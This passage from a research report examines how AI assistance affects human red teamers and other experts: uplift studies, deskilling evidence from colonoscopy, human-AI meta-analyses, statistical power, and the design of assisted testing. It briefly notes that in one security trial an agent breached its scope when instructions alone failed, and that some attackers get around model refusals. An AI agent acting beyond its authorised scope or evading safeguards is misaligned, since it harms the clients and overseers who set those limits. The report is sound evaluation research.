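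METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers choosier. Those who stayed were sometimes less likely to complete tasks that they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. The time spent on tasks became hard to measure because people worked on other things while an agent was running. Partly from conversations with participants, the researchers concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but they considered their data only very weak evidence of how much. METR (2026) repeats its earlier warning that programmers' reports of large speed-ups can be unreliable.

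Security researchers face the same difficulty. If the testers who benefit most from AI had refused to take part because they might have to work a day without it, the trial by Yu and colleagues would have understated the average gain.

### Faster programmers and slower reviewers

Later results make it less likely that the slowdown of early 2025 still applies. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which all participants had the same task, making a model-training script run faster. They had eight hours of active working time and used one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

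A fixed task prevents people from withholding the work they dislike, and nobody had to work without AI. But because the pilot only compared two models, it can't show whether either was better than no AI. The result shows how quickly a finding about one model can go out of date.

METR also studied a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It examined internal data and interviewed staff, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. This was not an experiment, and it doesn't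 show how any individual expert performed, but it would be surprising if AI were slowing the same staff down.

Individual gains can still create work for other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of updates needed revision.

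The maintainers of curl and the experts who checked findings in the trial by Yu and colleagues bore a similar burden. For a security company, the useful figure is the time from the start of a test to a checked report.

### Endoscopists after AI arrived

None of these experiments tested what professionals could do after AI help was taken away. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that could become cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

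*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Whether the doctors used it depended on the date, so they still performed some examinations without it.

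In the three months before the AI software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without it. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

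The researchers compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors, so the drop could also have come from something else that changed between the autumn and the winter. For example, doctors in the study found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 60% to 40%, the overall rate would fall from about 27% to 23% without any change in skill.

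Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. But Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have differed in unrecorded ways that the researchers could not adjust for, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap, because the time could significantly affect how many adenomas a doctor finds.

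Other details fit deskilling poorly. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without the software, though the doctors may instead have lost more skill than the software could make up for. Neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly.

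The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, perhaps because the best doctors had the most skill to lose. Some of those centres may also have been lucky in the first period. Luck could explain why their rates fell further than the others, but not why the average fell, since the researchers had not selected centres for their high rates.

Even if the effect is real, it may not be entirely bad. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors with reliable software may practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it unsafe only when nobody preserves the skills needed when the software is absent or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the original researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating rather than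 definitive.

### Studies that found no deskilling

A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis and found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

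| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Of the six experienced doctors, three had lower rates at the end than at the beginning and three had higher rates.

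The trial does not refute the Polish result, because its estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow a fall of about five percentage points. All the doctors completed the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, especially among the less experienced. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software.

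A third study resembles the Polish one more closely in this respect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors for three years at a single centre that installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Their detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates kept them. But the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could again mask a loss.

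AI may also be worth using even if it causes some deskilling. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 examinations in the US veterans' health system. Detection rates rose by four percentage points at facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at the others. The study did not test what doctors could do unaided.

The evidence on deskilling therefore remains thin. In October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in clinical reasoning in only one study, the Polish one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also cites two reviews of classroom research, covering 79 and 54 studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. Generative AI might have a different effect because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but nobody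 has established that it does.

The program that marks growths isn't a language model, but that matters less here than what it replaces, which is one visual skill that a doctor uses many times a week. A penetration tester uses many skills and may learn new ones by watching an agent. The Polish result would apply to testers only if they handed the same part of their work to an agent day after day and then had to do it alone, perhaps because a client forbids AI on a confidential network.

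Aviation suggests which skills testers would lose first. According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their ability to fly by hand but become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If testers are similar, someone who has delegated penetration tests for a year might still type database commands fluently but take longer to realize that the mail gateway is a dead end. They would also find it harder to supervise the agent.

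## What the pooled studies show

Experiments on AI assistance have mixed results, partly because they use different tasks, participants and models, and partly because small samples can mislead. A *meta-analysis* pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and to see when that effect is larger or smaller. The broadest meta-analyses of people working with AI report that, on average, people do better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together do worse than whichever of them does better alone.

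### One scale for points, minutes and ratings

To combine scores, times and ratings, researchers convert each result to *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average), with a correction for small samples.

Suppose 20 unaided testers average 50 points and 20 assisted testers average 56, with a standard deviation of 12 in each group. The difference is 6 points, or 0.50 standard deviations, which the correction for groups of this size reduces to *g* = 0.49. If the AI alone averages 60 over 20 runs, also with a standard deviation of 12, the assisted testers are 4 points behind it, so *g* is −0.33. The experiment contributes an effect of 0.49 to the pooled figure for augmentation and −0.33 to the one for synergy.

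By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means that the average assisted person does better than about 69% of unaided people. But *g* also depends on how much scores vary within a group, so the same gain in points produces a larger *g* when people's scores are closer together. For example, a gain of 6 points gives a *g* of about 1.0 in a group of experts whose scores have a standard deviation of 6.

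### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (synergy, an effect size of −0.23).

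Synergy depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. It averaged 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. One of the pooled studies shows this contrast using the same interface for different tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They correctly identified 81% of birds alone and 90% with the AI. Augmentation was +14 percentage points and synergy was −4 for reviews, while both were +9 for birds.

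Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust it. They would then accept a high ratio of right to wrong advice, which the break-even formula requires of anyone more accurate than their adviser.

Most of these experiments were unlike a penetration test. In 336 of the 370 comparisons, participants chose from fixed options or gave a number, and in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

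### Worse than the AI, or worse than the expert alone?

A separate analysis of the two groups makes the results easier to interpret. (Its synergy figures differ slightly from those above because it fits a separate statistical model to each group.)

| Who did better alone | Comparisons | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| People | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The two figures in the bottom row are equal, as they always are when people are better than the AI. People who outperformed the AI gained less from its help than people who did worse than it, but on average they still gained. The −0.53 is a loss compared with the AI alone, and the people in those experiments did much better with help than without it. The negative overall synergy is therefore not evidence that AI makes experts worse than they would be alone.

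The bottom row covers all groups whose average beat the AI's, not just experts, and includes the online workers who identified birds. An outstanding individual in a group that the AI outperformed is counted in the top row, where the group's average would hide any loss for that person. When Vaccaro and colleagues sorted the experiments by whether participants were experts, average augmentation was between 0.6 and 0.7 for both experts and non-experts.

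### The 2026 update

AutoAnalysis, the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. It pools 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Average augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, which is necessary to measure synergy. Among these, synergy averaged −0.35.

In studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI assistance did much better than unaided people when the AI was stronger than unaided people. When people were stronger than the AI, assistance did not give them this large advantage, but a smaller gain or no gain does not mean that assistance made them worse.

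Synergy was greater where people were stronger than the AI in the 2024 paper, while augmentation was greater where the AI was stronger in the update. These findings are compatible, and the table from the 2024 paper shows both patterns. A strong AI can correct many of a weaker person's mistakes, so the person improves a lot but may still do worse than the AI alone.

### Division of labour, explanations and feedback

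In the update, augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. The 2024 paper included only three such experiments, which suggest that the benefit depends on who does what. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Its assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, the AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. This also did better than either working alone.

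In the third, people edited summaries written by the AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people who wrote their own. Assistance made people's summaries slightly worse, much as ghostwritten drafts harmed the work of the expert copywriters studied by Chen and Chan.

The update also found greater augmentation when the AI explained its output, whereas the 2024 paper had found no significant effect of explanations. One possible reason for the mixed results is that only some studies told participants whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Average synergy was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17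 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI explained its output, average synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. If feedback does help, the pooled averages may underestimate how well red teamers perform with AI, since red teamers can often test a suggested attack within minutes. The averages would apply better to judgements that a tester can't check, such as whether to stop searching.

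### Skilled people in other fields

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% |
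| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Clinicians were more accurate with the AI than without it in all seven studies. They were more accurate than the AI alone in only three, the same three in which unassisted clinicians were more accurate than the AI. This is the same pattern as in the 2024 meta-analysis, but among trained professionals.

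In the colorectal lesion data, 21 endoscopists became more accurate with advice from an AI that was less accurate than they were. They ended up with the right answer in 77% of cases where only the AI had been right, and gave up the right answer in 36% of cases where only they had been right. The first rate is 2.1 times the second, and a ratio of about 1.4 would have been enough to break even. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing each case twice, since the endoscopists sometimes corrected a mistake that the AI had also made. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI.

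AI help may be less likely to make people perform worse when they can converse with the model than when it only gives them a recommendation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. Accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama alone did worse than the average person. The least able people gained most, and the researchers could not confidently identify anyone whom the help would be expected to harm. But each participant answered only about three questions alone, far too few to detect a modest loss for one person.

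In a second dataset, people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not talk to it. They did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. The tasks and models also differed from those in the first dataset, so the lack of conversation may not fully explain the result.

Programming is closer to red teaming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found an average productivity gain of 0.33 across 14 studies. The gain was 0.73 in laboratories, but the gains of 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects did not differ significantly from zero. Participants' experience made no significant difference, though 14 studies are too few to rule one out. If security work is similar, short exercises on unfamiliar targets may overstate how much AI helps a team that already knows its systems.

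### How often help does harm

AI help can improve performance on average and still make people worse in many comparisons. In the 2026 update, more than 90% of the variation in results reflected real differences between comparisons rather than sampling error. The 2024 paper's results allow a rough estimate of how often help made people worse. Where people were better than the AI, the average augmentation was 0.39, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.70. If those effects follow a bell curve, help made people worse in about 29% of such comparisons. Where the AI was stronger, the same calculation gives about 10%.

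Chance probably exaggerates this contrast. Suppose people and an AI would both average 70 in the long run, and people with AI help would average 75. If the unaided group happens to score 73, the experiment counts as one in which people were stronger, and augmentation is only 2. If the group happens to score 67, the AI counts as stronger and augmentation is 8, even though the long-run averages are the same in both cases.

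Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled two studies of diagnosis and treatment decisions and found that language models raised clinicians' scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points. The range they predicted for a similar new study ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average may be a poor guide to the next study's result.

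### Weaknesses in the pooled evidence

In both the 2024 paper and the update, smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, possibly because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Removing outlying experiments from the update reduced augmentation from 0.53 to 0.45 and moved synergy from −0.35 to −0.20, so outliers don't entirely explain either result.

AI agents found the papers for the update, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent from another developer also checked its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full review, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even when a check of 30 papers finds no errors, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain them, and the auditing agent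 could miss the same errors as the agents it checked.

The findings about relative strength, division of labour and explanations are also exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also use better models or easier tasks, so the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

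Security is poorly represented. The 12 earlier reviews that helped start the update's search covered subjects such as education, programming, creativity and medicine, but not security. The pooled scores also leave out much of what matters to Ruth's client, for whom one scan of the payroll network could outweigh several extra findings. A reviewer quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* objected that average performance misses rare, serious errors, which are often the reason for keeping a person involved.

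Both meta-analyses include only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the results concern models that skilled people could still outperform. As models improve, more experts will move from the bottom row of the 2024 table to the top row.

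## How to read the scores of people working with models

Developers and governments also use the scores of people working with AI to judge how dangerous a model is or how safe a system is. If people with access to a model do little better at a harmful task than people without it, a developer may conclude that the model is not very dangerous. If an AI-assisted red team finds few flaws in a system, the owner may conclude that the system is fairly safe. Either conclusion can be too optimistic when assistance makes people perform worse.

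### From a small uplift to a harmless model

Uplift studies of dangerous tasks usually compare people who have a model with people who have only public tools, such as search engines. Suppose people succeed 30% of the time without the model and 35% of the time with it, while the model alone succeeds 60% of the time. Augmentation is only five percentage points, which understates the danger from an attacker who lets the model work alone. The people in the study held the model back, perhaps by rejecting good advice or sticking to their own first idea, and the researchers would miss this unless they also tested the model alone.

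A strong performance with a model can also overstate how much the model helped. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with little relevant training plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some assisted plans earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A person who writes an impressive plan with a model might have written one nearly as good with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues add that ordinary red teaming can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but can't measure how much access to the model helps people in general.

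### From an empty report to a safe system

Suppose the freight company's managers think there is a 50% chance that their network contains a certain serious flaw. They hire the ten independent testers from the coverage example, who together would find such a flaw 89% of the time without AI. If the team reports nothing, the managers should lower their estimate to about 10%.

If testers all follow one route suggested by an AI model, they find the flaw only 40% of the time. When they report no flaw, there is still about a 38% chance that it exists. Managers who trusted that result as much as one from the same testers following different routes would underestimate the risk almost fourfold.

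When AI assistance helps testers find flaws, a report with no findings is stronger evidence that a system is secure. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 65% of assisted testers and 15% of unaided testers made findings on the internal network. Suppose a client with a similar network puts the chance that an outsider can get in at 50%, and hires one tester, who fails. At those rates, the client's estimate should fall to 46% if the tester worked without AI and to 26% if the tester had the AI agent. So the client needs to know how often testers who work that way find existing flaws, not just whether the tester used AI.

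### RAND's two studies

Two studies by RAND, a US research organization, show how quickly a reassuring score can go out of date. In one, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools and half without. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers.

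Overall, access to AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest of the three attacks, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical skill. Almost nobody completed the other two, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as AI helping them get started. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

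RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, and that all the challenges together cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person did little beyond dealing with stalled processes.

| | Trial with people | Re-test |
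|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Tools | Chatbots | A coding agent that runs commands itself |
| The person's role | Carrying out the attack with the chatbot's advice | Giving simple prompts and dealing with stalled processes |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody completed them | The agent solved them all |

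The model, the tools and the person's role all changed between the two results, so comparing them doesn't show whether the participants had been holding the AI back. At least three explanations fit both results. The 2025 models may have been too weak to solve the harder challenges under any conditions. They may have been capable enough but limited by a chat window, where a person had to carry every command and result back and forth. Or the participants may have asked the wrong questions and ignored good answers.

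Other research shows that changing only the model or only the tools can greatly affect scores. In the university hacking contest, the best agent scored more than four times as many points with its best model as with its weakest. Lin and colleagues built an agent, ARTEMIS, which placed second overall against ten professionals and six existing agents. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* argues that better software around the model can solve many of the problems agents have with complex tasks.

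*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) has the same limitation as RAND's pair. It compares an older version of the hacking tool PentestGPT, which ran the model Kimi K2.5 and relied on a human operator, with a newer autonomous version running Claude Opus 4.8. Both the model and the system changed, so the paper treats the comparison as a measure of how far capabilities have moved, not as an explanation of why they moved.

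To isolate the person's effect, RAND would need to run one agent on the same challenges many times, with a participant directing it in a random half of the runs. The trial by Yu and colleagues comes closer, because the agent working alone had the same model, software and time limit as the assisted testers. But the researchers ran the agent alone only once.

The re-test has other weaknesses. One model used progress another model had already made on a target, so not every success started from scratch. The challenges also had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests leave out whatever AI adds to the defence, and call for tests against active defenders.

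Even so, the two studies together show that the trial was already a poor guide to what novices could do when RAND published it on May 28, 2026. The re-test describes what AI could do that April. The trial may have accurately measured what a 2025 chatbot added for its participants, but by then a reader would have been wrong to take it as evidence about AI and hacking in general.

### When a study finds no difference

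A study can fail to find a statistically significant difference even when the true effect is large. A study's *power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none.

Suppose 60% of experts complete a task alone and assistance lowers this to 50%. For completion rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

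(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives about 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 people per group.

| Fall in completion rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 40% | 95 |
| 60% to 30% | 40 |
| 60% to 20% | 20 |

No security experiment with experts has come close to 385 people per group. Yu and colleagues had 20 people in each condition, Basque and colleagues had 24 experts in all, and Meta had 31. With 20 people per group, a study would miss a real fall from 60% to 50% about nine times out of ten, and could reliably detect only a fall to around 20%.

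Small studies also exaggerate the losses they detect. With 20 people per group, a difference must be about 30 points to count as significant. If the true loss is 10 points, any study of that size that reports a significant loss overstates it about threefold.

An experiment can need fewer than 385 people per group if it scores partial progress, which gives more information than pass or fail, or if it tests each expert both with and without AI. For example, if 15% of experts would succeed only without AI and 5% only with it, testing about 155 experts in both conditions would be enough to detect the 10-point loss. That is still several times as many people as any of the security experiments had.

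The confidence interval shows which effects a study can't rule out. In Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Although the two rates are close, the 95% interval for their ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut completion by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

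Only nine people finished the sequence, which left little room for AI to make completion rates worse, so the researchers also looked at partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Using a model they fitted after seeing the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval around that estimate also includes a decrease. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI brought a modest benefit but did not substantially increase completion.

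Anyone who wants to claim that assistance does no harm should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then check whether the interval excludes a loss that large. Doria and colleagues did something similar when they ruled out a shortfall of more than one point between the strongest agents and the best people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, recommends that reports of uplift experiments state which effects the experiment had enough power to detect.

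### Other ways to misread a score

A fixed order of sessions can make a model look better or worse than it is, as in Meta's experiment. Part of the study by Gupta and colleagues has a similar problem. Some participants wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model's help on the next. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so a second day of thinking could explain part of the improvement.

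Refusals can hide what a model is capable of. In RAND's trial, half the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. Refusals matter when measuring how much a public chatbot helps an ordinary attacker, but much less for an attacker who can get around the safeguards or an authorized red team with special access. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests), so their trial comes closer to measuring what the models could contribute.

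A model's behaviour can also change during a study. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports what 16 researchers who had worked on uplift studies said about their methods. One of them, who was working on a cybersecurity study, noticed the model refusing more often after an update and could no longer access the earlier version. If some participants work before such a change and others after it, their average score does not measure how people perform with either version.

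Participants may also not yet know how to use the tool. Another of the researchers expected complete beginners with AI to gain little at first and perhaps succeed after six months of practice. A study of how well people use a model now can't show what they will do with it in a few years, yet a developer about to release the model may care more about the later result. Similarly, if experts do worse in their first week with a new agent, that loss could disappear as they learn to use it. A study of enthusiasts, however, could make the tool look better than it would be for an average red team.

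The choice of task also limits the conclusion. Researchers can test only a few ways of carrying out an attack, and as one person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out, finding no uplift for one way does not rule it out for the others.

Some programmers stayed out of a METR study because they refused to work without AI. If that happens in a red-teaming study, the remaining volunteers may be the people AI helps least, and the study could wrongly find that AI does harm. Others agree to work without AI but use it secretly, which makes the groups with and without AI more alike and can hide harm as easily as benefit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that performance bonuses may encourage such cheating. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' computers, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally.

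When one success is enough, as when a hospital wants to know whether anybody can break in, the best attacker's score matters more than the average. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the best score came from someone without AI. But larger groups tend to have higher best scores, so readers should compare best scores only between groups of similar size.

Counting findings has the opposite problem, because the count includes repeats. In the same trial, the assisted testers reported 173% more accepted findings than the unaided testers, but as a group only 68% more distinct ones. The 173% figure reflects what a typical tester produced, while the 68% figure reflects what a client who hired all 20 would learn.

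Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for any of these measures, as METR's first study of programmers showed. In the biology trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. The results of a survey would have depended on whom the researchers asked and when.

### What a study should report

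Researchers could prevent most of these misreadings by reporting a few more things.

| What to report | What readers could otherwise get wrong |
|---|---|
| Scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, with the same model, tools and time limit | They blame the model for people's difficulty in using it, or credit it with what people could do anyway |
| Results by skill, measured before the study | They overlook harm to experts behind an average gain |
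| The best result and team coverage, beside the average | They overlook a loss at the top or many copies of one finding |
| Findings that reviewers rejected | They ignore the work that false or trivial claims create |
| Model version, tools, computing budget, refusals and dates of testing | They apply an old result to a newer system |
| Confidence intervals | They take a missing difference as proof of no harm |

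The computing budget belongs on the list because the model-only score depends on it. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, and they saw no sign of levelling off. An assisted team could therefore beat a model with a small budget but lose to the same model with a large one.

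Yu and colleagues already report much of this, but not scores by level of experience or repeated runs of the agent alone.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines and a template for stating results. The template includes the people and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect and its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. Using it, one could write that eight hours with Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised 20 mostly experienced testers' average score by 39.2 points, compared with 20 similar testers who had no language model. Claiming that AI improves penetration testing in general would require further studies.

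### The case against a demanding standard

Skilled people are expensive and hard to find. Two groups of 385 would require 770 experts. Paying them for one day would cost about $116,000 at the penetration-testing trial's rate of $150 a day. An eight-hour day would cost $924,000 at the $150 an hour that METR first paid its programmers. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. The median study discussed in the interviews had only 110 participants, and many of those studies did not need experts.

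*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the number of participants needed to detect the 10-point loss from 385 to about 650 per group. The paper acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet its demands, but argues against a lighter version because strength in one part of a study cannot make up for a gap in another. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

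Delay is also a problem, because if researchers spend a year recruiting hundreds of experts, the model they test may be obsolete before they finish. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defends smaller, descriptive studies of how people and AI work together. It argues that rules about statistical power fit such studies less well, though it still prefers larger ones where possible. A study of six experts could show that a model's first suggestion kept two of them on the wrong machine all day, but not how often this happens to experts in general.

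These are good reasons not to require 770 experts, but most of the proposed reporting needs no extra people. Researchers already know which model they used and when, and they can count duplicates and rejected findings in their existing reports. Testing the model alone can also be cheap. RAND's re-test cost less than $20. Only reliable results broken down by skill require many more experts, and several small studies could together supply enough of them if each published every participant's skill level and score.

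## How to design assisted red teaming

Every safeguard against these losses takes time or reduces the model's help, so a red team should choose those that address a loss it is likely to suffer. Most of the evidence from security shows that a problem exists but does not show that a particular remedy works.

| Problem | Measure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Testers write down their own hypotheses before seeing the model's | Tested in other fields, with mixed results |
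| Anchoring | The model gives evidence instead of a verdict | One security study of tone, plus tests in other fields |
| Homogenization | Some testers work without the model | Reasoned, partly from a security trial |
| Homogenization | Testers get different targets or models | Reasoned for targets, weak evidence from writing for models |
| Homogenization | Findings that nobody else made earn more | Tested in writing, with mixed results |
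| Diluted craft | The model does routine parts and the expert keeps naming, hypotheses and final judgement | Correlations in a security experiment |
| Diluted craft and deskilling | Testers regularly practise without the model | Reasoned, from thin evidence in medicine |
| False findings | Each claim links to its evidence | Reasoned in security, related evidence from legal work |
| Scope violations | Technical controls limit what the agent can reach | Reasoned, after instructions failed in a security trial |

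### Making people commit first

Ruth could protect herself from a bad first suggestion by forming her own view before asking the model for one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes such a procedure for accountants, who record a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 before seeing the model's answer. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or makes people hold more firmly to their own wrong ideas.

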